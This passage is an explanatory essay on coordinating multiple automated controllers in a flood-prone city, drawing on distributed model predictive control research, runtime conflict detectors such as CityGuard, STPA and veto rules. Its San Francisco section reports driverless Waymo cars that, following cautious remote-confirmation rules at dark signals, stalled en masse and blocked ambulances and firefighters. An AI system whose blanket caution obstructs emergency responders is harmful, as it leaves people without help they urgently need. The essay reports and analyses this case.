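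One improvement is for the controllers to exchange their planned settings, so that each can predict how the others will affect it and revise its own plan. They can repeat this for many rounds before acting. If the plans stop changing, the controllers have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no controller can reduce its own loss by changing its plan alone. This equilibrium may be far from the *joint optimum*, the set of plans with the lowest total loss.

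*Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rawlings and Stewart, 2007) illustrates three possible outcomes with two controllers. Their plans may settle close to the joint optimum or far from it. They may also fail to settle, even though an equilibrium lies close to the optimum, and instead run to the edge of the permitted range. The canal gates with *a* = 1.5 are an extreme case of the third outcome, because their target is both an equilibrium and the joint optimum.

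Rawlings and Stewart attribute the bad outcomes in all three cases to competition. Each controller revises its plan in response to plans that the others are about to abandon. Missing information can't explain the outcomes, because each controller knows exactly how the others' actions affect it. If the controllers exchange plans before acting, the plans swing back and forth instead of the gates, which protects the motors. But when time runs out, the controllers still have to apply whatever plans they have.

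Venkat, Rawlings and Wright (2005), in *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control*, simulated a plant with seven inputs and seven outputs, divided between two controllers. After the controllers had exchanged plans 100 times, the plans had still not converged, and applying them made the plant unstable. Rawlings and Stewart report the same instability in simulations of a distillation column and of a reactor with a separator. In a third example, exchanging plans kept the plant stable, but the control cost was almost twice that of central control and about the same as with no communication.

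Exchange can still be very valuable. In a simulation described below, it reduced the cost from 185 to 4.69. But it offers no guarantee, so a designer would have to check the particular combination of controllers before relying on it.

### What changes when the controllers share an objective

Stewart, Venkat and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative distributed model predictive control*, leave each controller in charge of its own equipment but have all of them minimise the same weighted sum of losses. At each sampling time the method works as follows:

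1. Each controller treats the others' latest plans as fixed and finds the settings of its own equipment that give the lowest total loss.
2. It moves its plan part of the way towards those settings.
3. The controllers exchange plans and repeat these steps until the plans settle or time runs out.
4. Each applies the first step of its plan, and the process starts again with new measurements.

The total predicted loss never rises from one round to the next. Each controller chooses its new settings to minimise the total, so if only one controller adopted its new settings, the total would fall or stay the same. The new plan is an average of the plans produced by these one-controller changes. Because the total loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the loss of the average plan can't exceed the average of those plans' losses. The controllers can therefore stop after any round and still have a usable plan,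 which matters during a flood, when time is short.

In the canal gate example with *a* = 1.5, suppose both controllers minimise the sum of the two losses and move halfway to their calculated settings. After one round, both gates are at 0.385, close to the target of 0.4, and the total loss has fallen from 2 to about 0.003. The coupling is as strong as before, but the controllers no longer overreact because each stops short of settings that would raise its neighbour's loss.

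Stewart and colleagues compared the designs on a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator that sends some of its output back to the start. The controllers had to change the concentration of the product.

| Design | What each controller minimises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | Total loss | 1.76 |
| Shared objective, ten rounds | Total loss | 1.94 |
| Shared objective, one round | Total loss | 3.12 |
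| Exchange of plans only | Its own loss | 4.69 |
| No exchange | Its own loss | 185 |

How quickly performance improves with more rounds varies between plants. In the distillation column that Rawlings and Stewart describe, controllers with a shared objective performed 269 percent worse than central control after one round and 1.3 percent worse after ten. One round kept both plants stable, but good performance required more.

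These results depend on assumptions that a city may not satisfy. The proofs use linear models, in which doubling an action doubles its effect, and bowl-shaped losses. An underpass that closes at a certain depth violates both assumptions. Averaging a plan to keep the gate shut with a plan to open it fully gives a half-open gate, which may flood both sites. The proof of stability allows for errors in estimating the plant's current state if those errors shrink over time, but it assumes that the model is right.

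Controllers that share a limit can also get stuck at a poor result. Suppose two pumps share a power supply that can run only one of them at full speed, and the less useful pump is using all the power. Slowing that pump makes the overall result worse unless the other speeds up, and the other can't speed up until power is free, so neither controller can improve the result alone. Stewart and colleagues show that their basic method remains stable in such cases but may miss the best result. They solve this by letting both controllers plan the shared quantity.

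Coordinating controllers also takes a lot of communication. UC Santa Barbara's *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, a page on Stewart's research, explains that every controller needs every other controller's plan after each round, which can be more complicated than sending everything to one central computer. Rawlings and Stewart suggest using the layout of a plant to cut unnecessary messages, because most units directly affect only their neighbours. Fifteen years later, *Stability and Robustness of Distributed Suboptimal Model Predictive Control* (2022) still identified the number of rounds as a major drawback of distributed methods.

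The hardest requirement for a city to meet is probably that each controller has access to the others' models and objectives. Rawlings and Stewart say that these are "available for the asking", which is reasonable in a factory with one owner. Venkat and colleagues argue that a shared objective also suits networks with several owners, because no central body has to take control. This solves only part of the organisational problem. A flood authority would keep control of its gates, but it would need a usable model of the hospital's losses, and somebody would have to set the weights in the shared objective.

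Most of this evidence comes from simulated chemical plants. Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed MPC Strategies with Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, extended the shared-objective method to power networks, but these too are a single type of system. A simulation from George Mason University comes closer to the four-controller city. *Designing Agent-based Simulation to Assess the Impact of Coordination Schemes* models the water pipes and roads of Tampa, Florida, as two linked networks. Software agents stand in for the people who decide on repairs, such as maintenance crews, under three arrangements:

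- The agents don't communicate.
- One agent leads and the others follow.
- The agents form coalitions without a central authority.

The researchers simulated failures of different sizes, examined how the agents allocated resources, and ranked how well each arrangement restored the networks. They present the framework as a way for a municipality to find the best arrangement for its own networks, so the results don't establish that one arrangement is best everywhere. The simulation also has little bearing on whether real-time controllers would swing between their limits, because repair decisions take place over much longer periods than gate movements.

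### Counting the losses of others

Researchers who study side effects in AI propose a related remedy, usually for one agent at a time. They add the losses of others to the quantity that the agent minimises. Li and colleagues' position paper gives a simple version, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's original goal. The penalty is a coefficient α multiplied by a measure of harmful behaviour, which in their example is hoarding a shared resource.

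The flood controller minimises a loss, so the penalty is added to that loss. The controller then minimises (*u* − 1)² + α × 2*u*², and its best opening becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 2α).

| α | Gate opening | Actual total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

A coefficient of 1 gives the joint minimum. With a coefficient of 10, the controller keeps the gate almost shut, which avoids a small harm to the hospital but allows nearly the full flood loss.

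To use this rule, the flood controller needs estimates of how much the gate raises the water in the underpass, how much that delays ambulances and how much harm the delay does. It also has to predict the hospital's response, because the harm is much smaller if dispatchers have already rerouted the ambulances. And it needs the hospital's loss on the same scale as its own. Other organisations hold most of this information, which changes as roads close and wards fill.

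A rough estimate can still be useful. If the flood controller estimates the hospital's loss as 0.5*u*² when it is actually 2*u*², it opens the gate to 2/3. The actual total loss is then 1, compared with 2 if it ignored the hospital and 2/3 if it used the correct formula. An estimate that is a quarter of the true value therefore still removes three quarters of the avoidable loss. This is partly because the loss curves are smooth. If the underpass becomes impassable at an opening of 0.6, opening the gate to 2/3 still cuts off the hospital.

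Some designs need less knowledge because they penalise any large change an agent makes to its surroundings, compared with doing nothing. This works for a cleaning robot, which can usually stop without causing harm. But the water in a canal keeps rising while a flood gate stays still, and the penalty would discourage opening the gate even when that would save a substation.

### Controllers that are still learning

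The models so far assume that each controller responds to the others in a fixed way. But a learned policy changes as it trains, and the results of its trials depend partly on the other controllers. If those controllers are also learning, its older experience becomes misleading.

Suppose a flood controller has opened its gate in 100 simulated storms. In the first 90, the traffic controller closed the underpass early and the harm score for traffic was 10. The traffic controller then learned that early closures cause queues and began to wait, so the score in the last 10 storms was 60. The flood controller's average score across all 100 storms is 15, but opening the gate now leads to a score of 60. If the flood controller adjusts by opening the gate less often, closing the underpass early becomes less useful, and the traffic controller's past data also becomes outdated.

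Developers can train all the controllers together in one simulator, discard old experience sooner, or freeze the other controllers while one learns. Freezing gives the learner a stable environment, but it is a form of turn-taking, which left one canal gate fully open and the other shut. Joint training requires the owners to share simulators and agree when to release new versions. Even then, an update to one controller can invalidate what the others have learned.

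Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind rely on coordination designed in advance, which is impractical when different organisations build and release agents independently. They want the penalties themselves to adapt as agents gain experience of one another. In their equation, a penalty moves towards an equilibrium value at a speed proportional to its remaining distance, so they assume that it will settle. The canal gates also had an equilibrium but moved away from it, so designers of adaptive penalties would have to show that theirs settle.

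### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the road. Although the event began with an equipment failure, it shows how a rule that is cautious for one vehicle can cause trouble across a fleet.

The substation belongs to Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which commissioned an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent. KTVU's *PG&E: Multiple factors led to massive San Francisco outage* summarises the findings. Humid air entered the open-sided building and condensed on the back of an insulating board, which better coordination between controllers would not have prevented. Moisture, contamination and contact between the board and a circuit breaker allowed current to leak across the board's surface, and an electrical flash started the fire. About 130,000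 customers lost power. Crews had replaced a damaged breaker the month before but left a scorched and warped insulating panel in place, according to SFist's *Report Reveals December PG&E Substation Fire, Outages Caused By Moisture Buildup* (2026). PG&E said it had seen no warning of an imminent fire.

The trouble on the roads came more from how systems interacted. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company adopted these checks early in its deployment, out of caution. On the day of the fire, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many requested confirmation at about the same time, so replies took longer and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

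A car that waits for advice from a remote operator is being cautious, and the wait is short if only a few cars ask at once. The outage caused many cars to ask at around the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If 1,500 cars asked at once and each reply took a minute, 70 operators would need more than 20 minutes to clear the queue. The real requests were more spread out, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly such a queue can grow.

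City officials reviewed the effects of the outage at a hearing in March. More than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled, and at least three directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop more than once, so the number of cars may have been lower. KQED reported that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

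SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. The power outage had disabled the traffic signals, the cars had stopped because the signals were dark, and the stopped cars then obstructed crews heading to the source of the outage. It is unclear whether this prolonged the outage.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and policy, noted that robotaxis had blocked other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If so, the competition that Rawlings and Stewart found between controllers can arise even among vehicles with one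 owner and the same software.

Waymo paused its service and directed cars to park after officials urged people to stay off the streets. It later gave its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests, but it doesn't make a car account for the ambulance behind it. The city's emergency management and fire departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, but a company representative said at the hearing that he couldn't commit to that.

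Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) cite the blackout in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* to argue that systems can each meet their own obligations while their combined effect harms residents. This argument fits the stalled cars better than the fire, because the damaged panel was a fault inside one system that ordinary maintenance might have caught.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas in February 2021, people following power-emergency procedures cut off electricity to some of the sites that supplied fuel to power stations. Severe cold had raised demand for heating while power plants were failing. Early on 15 February, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers. The cuts peaked at about 20,000 megawatts. Disconnecting customers was the correct response for the power system considered alone. When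 demand exceeds supply, a grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can collapse.

Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and the wells, compressors and processing plants that supply it often need electricity. During the power cuts, utilities generally tried to spare circuits with critical customers, such as hospitals, but most gas sites were not on their lists of these customers. Some gas sites therefore lost power, which reduced the fuel available to power plants.

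As an invented example, suppose the grid is short by 1,000 megawatts, and every 100 megawatts of cuts eventually removes 20 megawatts of generation by disconnecting gas sites. Cutting 1,000 megawatts leaves a new shortage of 200, cutting those 200 leaves another 40, and so on, to a total of 1,250 megawatts of cuts. If every 100 megawatts of cuts removed 100 or more of generation, cuts could never end the shortage. Each correction would push this system further in the same direction, whereas the canal gates swing back and forth.

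Equipment failure was again the main cause. The joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that frozen equipment caused the most generator outages, followed by fuel problems. Freezing also reduced gas production more than power loss did. Sparing every gas site from the power cuts would still have left Texas with a serious shortage, though probably a smaller one. Identifying those sites before a storm requires only an up-to-date list shared by the gas companies and the utilities, not new control software.

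## Finding conflicts before the gate moves

In Texas, a shared list of gas sites would have exposed one conflict before the storm arrived. Many other conflicts depend on weather, traffic and what other controllers are doing, so no fixed list can capture them. Engineers can look for them while designing the controllers, and again each time a controller proposes an action. Researchers at the University of Virginia developed an early version of this second check between 2016 and 2019.

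### How actions conflict

The simplest conflicts involve a single device. *CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) describes software that checks actions before they reach a city's equipment. Two services may send one traffic signal opposite commands, red and green. They may set different values, such as speed limits of 60 and 70 mph. They may also disagree on how long a command should last, as when an emergency service holds a light green for ten minutes and a congestion service needs it red every two minutes. *Detection of Runtime Conflicts among Services in Smart Cities* (Ma, Preum and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which one service sets a water level for a coming storm while another needs a different level for a ship to anchor.

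Software can find conflicting commands to a single device by comparing the commands that device receives. Conflicts are harder to find when different devices affect the same place, such as when an emergency service is evacuating a district while a traffic service sends vehicles into it. Effects can also add up. If a canal gate and a drainage pump each put 12 centimetres of water into an underpass that tolerates 20, either action is safe alone, but together they close the road. Order matters too, because some actions are safe only after another controller has acted.

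Two services can conflict through their effects on a third system. Ma, Stankovic and Feng (2017), in *Runtime Monitoring of Safety and Performance Requirements in Smart Cities*, simulated an event service that closes streets to vehicles and a traffic service that adjusts signals. The closures alone had no effect on pedestrians, but the traffic service could respond to the resulting congestion with longer green lights in one direction, which kept pedestrians waiting to cross from the other. Each service alone stayed within the limit on waiting pedestrians, but together they exceeded it after about 155 seconds. Comparing their commands would not have revealed the conflict, because one closes streets and the other changes lights.

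### From a proposed action to a warning

A run-time detector sits between the controllers and the equipment. CityGuard works roughly as follows:

1. A controller sends its proposed action to the detector. The message names the device, the service, the change, its duration and any other action that must come first or happen at the same time.
2. The detector copies the current state of the city into a simulator.
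3. It simulates each action alone and sends back any that breaks a written requirement.
4. It compares actions that use the same device, including commands still in force.
5. It simulates the actions together and checks the predicted states of the city against the requirements.
6. It approves the actions that pass and reports the others as conflicts.

CityGuard then settles most conflicts by a fixed order of priority, while CityResolver, a later system, compares alternative solutions.

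Checking each action alone saves time, but it could rule out the best option for the canal gate. Opening the gate fully is acceptable only after the other controllers have prepared for it. If the controllers submit their parts of this plan separately, the detector rejects the gate movement before simulating the whole plan, so they would need to submit the plan as one package.

### Writing a requirement that software can check

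A detector needs requirements precise enough to calculate. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. It combines comparisons, such as "depth is below 20 centimetres", with "and", "or" and "not", and with three time operators: "always", "eventually" and "until". A requirement for the hospital road might be that the water stays below 20 centimetres for the next two hours. With *d* for depth in centimetres and time in minutes, this becomes:

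always from 0 to 120: *d* < 20

The detector can also calculate a *margin*, which measures by how much a forecast meets the requirement. Here the margin at each moment is 20 − *d*. Because the requirement must always hold, the margin for the whole period is the lowest of these values. The depths below are invented.

| Minutes from now | Depth, gate shut | Margin | Depth, gate fully open | Margin |
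|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| 30 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| 60 | 6 | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| 90 | 7 | 13 | 26 | −6 |
| 120 | 8 | 12 | 31 | −11 |

With the gate shut, the water stays 12 centimetres below the limit, but with the gate fully open it rises 11 centimetres above it. If the water rises steadily between readings, it crosses the limit after 70 minutes, so the city would have that long to clear the road. *RTAMT* (2025) presents a tool for calculating such margins while a system runs.

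This requirement is easy to check but badly chosen. Opening the gate after preparation also fails it, because much the same water enters the underpass, even though the hospital suffers far less harm. A better requirement would be that, at every moment, either the depth is below 20 centimetres or ambulances are using another route. For "or", the calculation takes the larger of the two margins, so the depth stops mattering once dispatchers have changed the route.

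Requirements can also conflict with each other. If the city requires both the substation and the hospital road to stay dry, every option fails and the detector can only report the failure. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Tests on city data and in simulated cities

The 2016 study tried to estimate how common conflicts would be by working out when eight imagined services would have acted, using 61 days of traffic, parking, weather, pollution and event data from Aarhus in Denmark. One service discourages driving in bad weather while another sends taxis to a concert, and 52.5 percent of the first service's actions conflicted with the second's. Ma and colleagues put the average rate of conflict between two services at 60.2 percent. But eight services form 28 pairs, and the study lists conflicts for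 only nine of them, so the average probably overstates how often two services picked at random would conflict.

They also described 41 possible future services and drew combinations at random. Two services had a 31 percent chance of conflicting over a device, 51 percent over the environment and 78 percent over effects on people. The researchers ran no controllers, so these figures depend on their own descriptions of the services.

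The researchers tested CityGuard in a simulation of lower Manhattan with 454 traffic lights and ten services at each of 20 locations. Without any services, emergency vehicles waited an average of 9.5 seconds. When each service ran alone, eight of the ten pushed the wait above the 10-second limit, and with CityGuard none did. The accident service, which blocks roads around a crash, caused the longest wait, 19.3 seconds, and CityGuard reduced it to 9.6. The paper reports this as a 101 percent improvement because it divides the saving by the shorter wait. Divided by the longer wait, the saving is 50 percent.

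With all ten services running, CityGuard reduced vehicle waiting time by 35 percent. It also cut "collisions" from up to 20 an hour to zero, but the simulator counts a collision whenever a vehicle gets too close to the one ahead. Services often conflicted over devices. In one simulated hour, 31,312 of the congestion service's 42,048 actions clashed with the air-pollution service.

The simulated city and CityGuard's forecasts both came from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The detector was therefore tested on a city that followed the same model it used for its forecasts, so the results are a poor guide to its performance in a real city.

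Requirements about whole districts are also hard to express in plain STL. *SaSTL* (Ma, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) adds operators that combine readings from an area, for instance into an average or maximum, and that count how many places meet a requirement. In one example, after an accident, at least one nearby hospital must have uncongested roads around it for the next hour. A canal city could similarly require at least one passable road to its hospital.

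The researchers collected 1,000 requirements from city codes, laws and standards, and graduate students judged which ones each notation could express in a single formula. Plain STL could express 18.4 percent, two earlier spatial versions 43.1 percent each, and SaSTL 95 percent. All 1,000 requirements already contained numbers, so the study provides little evidence about vaguer rules such as "keep the hospital accessible".

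They then simulated New York for 30 days with ten services and about 10,000 sensor nodes. A separate program resolved the conflicts that each monitor found, so the improvements below reflect both detection and resolution.

| | No monitor | STL | SaSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | Unknown | 219 | 173 |
| Emergency vehicle wait (seconds) | 20.32 | 12.93 | 11.88 |
| Vehicle wait (seconds) | 112.12 | 70.98 | 59.22 |

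Most of the reduction in emergency waits came from having any monitor. The fall in violations is harder to interpret because the two monitors checked different things. STL tested each location separately, while SaSTL often tested an average, which can meet a limit even when one location exceeds it. If three roads are dry and a fourth is flooded to 60 centimetres, the average depth is 15 centimetres, which is within a 20-centimetre limit. If one of those roads is the only access to a hospital, the city should check the maximum depth.

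*Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025), a newer paper in this line of research, cites SaSTL and addresses how to monitor equipment spread over many places. It remains unclear whether any city has let such a detector approve or block live commands.

### Digital twins of water, power and telecoms

A *digital twin* is a computer model built from data about the particular equipment it represents. Britain's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) joins data from power, water and telecoms companies to examine how flood damage spreads between their networks. The National Digital Twin programme's *CReDo Technical Report 4* (2022) describes the first version, in which each site is a point with an arrow to every site it supplies. A flood model marks the flooded sites. The program then follows the arrows from them and marks every site it reaches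 as failed.

The team had planned to remove the flooded sites and check which customers a working source could still reach, but the data didn't consistently identify sources and customers. If one of a hospital's two substations flooded, the planned method would count the hospital as supplied, while the method the team used would mark it as failed. The model also left out backup equipment such as generators. For both reasons, it would tend to exaggerate how far failures spread within these networks. It would also miss any failures that spread by road, because it didn't include roads.

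The team tested the model on part of a British town and acknowledged that the area was too small to show interesting interactions. The test showed that the companies' data could feed one joint model, but not that the model could find dangers the companies had missed.

The project's current phase runs from 2023 to 2027. According to *CReDO+*, a page by DAFNI, the research facility that hosts the platform, this phase covers energy, water and telecoms and is adding partial failures to the earlier options of "failed" and "working". In one of its examples, which resembles the canal city, a pumping station loses power, nearby roads flood, and engineers struggle to reach the station. Companies can see that a failure began in another company's network without seeing details of the equipment, which may make them more willing to share data.

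CReDo doesn't yet take live data, so it can't check a gate movement during a storm. Designers of a detector could still use it to decide which links to include. That would be useful because British operators still typically manage and model their networks separately, according to *Unlocking climate resilience through connected digital twins*, from Connected Places Catapult, the innovation body that leads CReDo.

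### Listing unsafe combinations in advance

Engineers can find many conflicts before installing a controller. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a design. Its premise, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, is that unsafe interactions can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could occur.

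A command is unsafe only in a particular context, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. Opening a canal gate is dangerous if cars are in the underpass and may be essential if the substation is about to flood. Analysts therefore ask when it would be unsafe to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. For three of the canal city's commands, the answers might include:

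| Command | Unsafe if given when | Unsafe if withheld when | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate fully | Ambulances still use the underpass | Water is nearing the substation | Before the underpass is clear | Gate stays open after the upper stretch has drained |
| Close the underpass with signals and barriers | The hospital has no other open route | The gate is about to open | After water reaches the road | Road reopens while still flooded |
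| Start the hospital generators | Fuel is low and no delivery can arrive | The substation is about to fail | After the mains supply fails | Generators stop before mains power is stable |

Almost every cell depends on another system, so a team that analyses only the gate would miss most of them. Three commands can also occur in six orders, and the gate comes last in only two. Ten controllers with five possible commands each have almost 10 million combinations, so analysts have to group similar cases.

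Analysts must also consider how each controller represents current conditions. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, calls this representation the controller's process model. If a road barrier jams halfway but signals that it has closed, the flood controller's process model will show an empty road, and the controller may open the gate and flood a road that still has traffic on it.

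Researchers have extended STPA to cover coordination. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies one such extension to a Norwegian programme of multi-drone missions. Observers recorded poor communication, unclear roles and mismatched intentions between operators and autonomous drones. A flood response could easily have the same problems, though we can't tell from drone missions how often.

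The table can supply requirements for the run-time detector. One would be that the gate stays shut until the underpass is closed, ambulances have another route and the generators are running. But if the traffic controller never confirms the closure, this rule keeps the gate shut while water reaches the substation, which the table also lists as unsafe. The rule therefore needs a time limit and an instruction for what to do when it expires.

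### How a detector can approve a harmful action

Suppose the canal city's detector models flood, traffic and power but not the hospital. It uses the safety limits given earlier as its requirements and checks the three options that need no preparation.

| | Flood (limit 50) | Traffic (limit 80) | Power (limit 50) | Detector's decision | Hospital, not modelled (limit 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
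| Keep the gate shut | 60 | 20 | 70 | Reject | 60 |
| Open halfway | 40 | 60 | 65 | Reject | 65 |
| Open fully | 10 | 70 | 10 | Approve | 90 |

The detector approves the only one of the three options that breaks the hospital's limit. Better rainfall forecasts wouldn't help, because the three predictions it uses are correct. Modelling the road isn't enough either, because a traffic model can accurately predict that the underpass will close and still count an ambulance as one more delayed vehicle. The approval could cause further harm if operators take it as evidence that someone has checked the whole city.

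Forecasts can also be wrong. At Oroville, managers relied on a predicted margin of 9 centimetres, and the lake went over the weir. A detector can use past forecast errors to decide how large a margin to require. Suppose the city has forecasts and measurements from 19 storms. It ranks them by how far the water rose above the forecast and finds that the 18th smallest error is 6 centimetres. If the next storm resembles those 19, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the water will rise no more than 6 centimetres above the forecast. The detector would then require a predicted margin of at least 6 centimetres.

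This calculation, a simple form of *conformal prediction*, is least reliable in an unprecedented storm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) is part of recent work on keeping such checks reliable when conditions differ from past data. CityGuard's forecasts can also be wrong because they assume that residents follow instructions, and some drivers will go around a barrier.

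Demanding a larger margin also produces more false alarms, and brief violations can already overwhelm operators. In the 2017 simulation by Ma, Stankovic and Feng, five services at ten locations produced 831 violations of the limit on vehicle waiting time in one evening hour, about 600 of which lasted less than five seconds. A city could report only longer violations, but how long it should wait before reporting one depends on the system. Five extra seconds in a traffic queue hardly matter, but water entering a switch room may cut the power in that time.

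The check also has to finish before the decision is due. Checking five New York requirements with SaSTL took 2,678.5 seconds, or about 45 minutes, by the standard method. Ma and colleagues cut this to 100.85 seconds by testing simple conditions first, such as whether a location is a school, and by dividing the work among eight parallel processes. That might be fast enough for a slowly rising canal. If every lakefront pump at London Avenue stopped, the water would rise a foot in five minutes by the earlier estimate, and the check would take about a third of that time. Simulation adds more time. Four controllers with five options each have 625 combinations, so simulating them all at one second each would take more than ten minutes.

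A detector can only enforce requirements it has been given. Ma, Preum and Stankovic acknowledge that services may have internal safety rules that CityGuard can't access. For example, hospital staff might know that one ward can't be evacuated by stairs but never have had a reason to tell the flood authority.

Written requirements can be wrong too, because people have to translate them into formulas. The 2017 monitoring paper gives three different limits for the increase in waiting pedestrians: 200 percent in its list of requirements, 100 percent in the formula beside it, and 20 percent in its description of the test. These are probably writing errors, but software would enforce whichever number someone entered.

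The same paper's formula for opposite commands joins them with "exclusive or". This works for two controllers, since the result is true when exactly one of them commands "open". With more than two, the result is usually read as true when an odd number do. If two controllers command the gate to open and two command it to shut, the result is false and the conflict is missed. Comparing the commands in pairs would detect it.

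## Giving every controller a veto

A detector can show that four controllers disagree about a gate, but the city still needs a rule for deciding what to do. The simplest is a *veto rule*, which lets any controller block a proposed action. It appeals to services with separate owners because no service has to accept a loss that another imposes.

### Where a veto works well

A veto protects a system that would otherwise lose every vote. In the canal-gate example, the flood and power controllers together hold 0.60 of the weight, so they can outvote the hospital controller whenever they agree. They will often agree, since both need to move water out of the upper stretch. The hospital could therefore be outvoted in storm after storm, even though nobody chose that outcome.

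The rule is also easy to audit. Each controller compares only its own harm under different options, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of ambulance delay equal one flooded cellar. An inspector needs to know only which controller blocked which option and what measurement it based the veto on.

The economists Buchanan and Tullock argued in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if any group can act only with everyone's consent, no member suffers a net loss from what the others do. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they accepted less than unanimity because reaching a decision takes time and effort.

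Those drawbacks are small where stopping is safe. Suppose the storm has passed and the traffic controller proposes to reopen the underpass. If the flood controller blocks this because more rain is on the way, drivers keep using the detour for another hour. A veto also works well when an owner wants to release a new version of a controller, since the old version can usually keep running while the other owners examine the new one.

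### The canal gate under a veto

With a veto, each controller can block any option that would raise its own harm score by more than 10 points compared with keeping the gate shut. The table shows how much each score would change.

| | Flood | Traffic | Power | Hospital | Who blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open halfway | −20 | +40 | −5 | +5 | Traffic |
| Open fully | −50 | +50 | −60 | +30 | Traffic, hospital |
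| Open fully after preparation | −48 | +35 | −55 | −30 | Traffic |

The traffic controller alone vetoes all three openings, so the gate stays shut. Flood harm is then 60 and power harm 70, both above their safety limits of 50. The prepared opening would have brought both within their limits and left traffic harm at 55, below its limit of 80. Even the hospital, which has the best claim to a veto, ends up with a harm of 60 instead of 30.

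Giving every system the same 10-point margin favors traffic, which has the least harm with the gate shut. Traffic harm can't exceed 30, while flood harm can reach 70 and power harm 80. A margin of 35 would allow the prepared opening, but a designer would need to know the scores in advance to choose it. It would also stop the hospital from blocking the unprepared opening, which raises hospital harm by 30.

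A veto on actions preserves the status quo, which is not safe in a rising flood. Keeping the gate shut also harms people, yet under this rule it needs nobody's consent. This weakens the economists' argument too, because a veto protects each party from harmful actions but lets one party impose the harm of inaction on all the others. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* criticises the ideal of deciding by consent more broadly, tracing it through liberal political theory from Locke onwards.

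### Veto players

Political scientists have studied the same effect in governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

A canal level can illustrate the first two effects. Suppose the level is 3.6 metres, and each controller accepts any level closer to its target than the current one. Controllers with targets of 2.0 and 3.0 metres can agree on anything between 2.4 and 3.6. Adding a third with a target of 2.4 changes nothing, because it accepts everything in that range. But adding one with a target of 3.5 leaves only levels between 3.4 and 3.6, and adding one with a target above 3.6 leaves no level that every controller accepts.

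Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says that the other veto players "absorb" one like the third controller, whose veto adds nothing to theirs. Likewise, the hospital's veto over the gate blocks only the unprepared full opening, which traffic also blocks, so removing it would change nothing. Removing traffic's veto would unblock two of the three openings. A designer therefore learns little from counting vetoes without considering what each holder wants.

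Tsebelis cites the European Union's Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on laws, as evidence for the theory. In practice the Council needed unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This fits the theory, though one case can't separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the governments' wish for a single market, which also led them to change the rule.

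The theory predicts only how hard it is to leave the status quo, and Tsebelis stresses that stability can be good or bad depending on what it preserves. Predicting the outcome requires knowing what each veto player wants and who makes the proposals. Tsebelis links having many veto players to an "inability to adapt to exogenous shocks". This is the danger at the canal gate, where controllers may have only an hour to respond, while a parliament usually has months. He also expects judges and officials to make more decisions themselves when a political system can't act. Staff at a deadlocked gate might likewise start moving it by hand.

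### Avoiding endless reversals

A veto does have one mathematical advantage. Suppose four controllers have one vote each, three votes are enough to replace one option with another, and the controllers rank options A to D as follows:

| Controller | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Three controllers prefer gate position A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. Whatever position the gate is in, three controllers would vote to move it.

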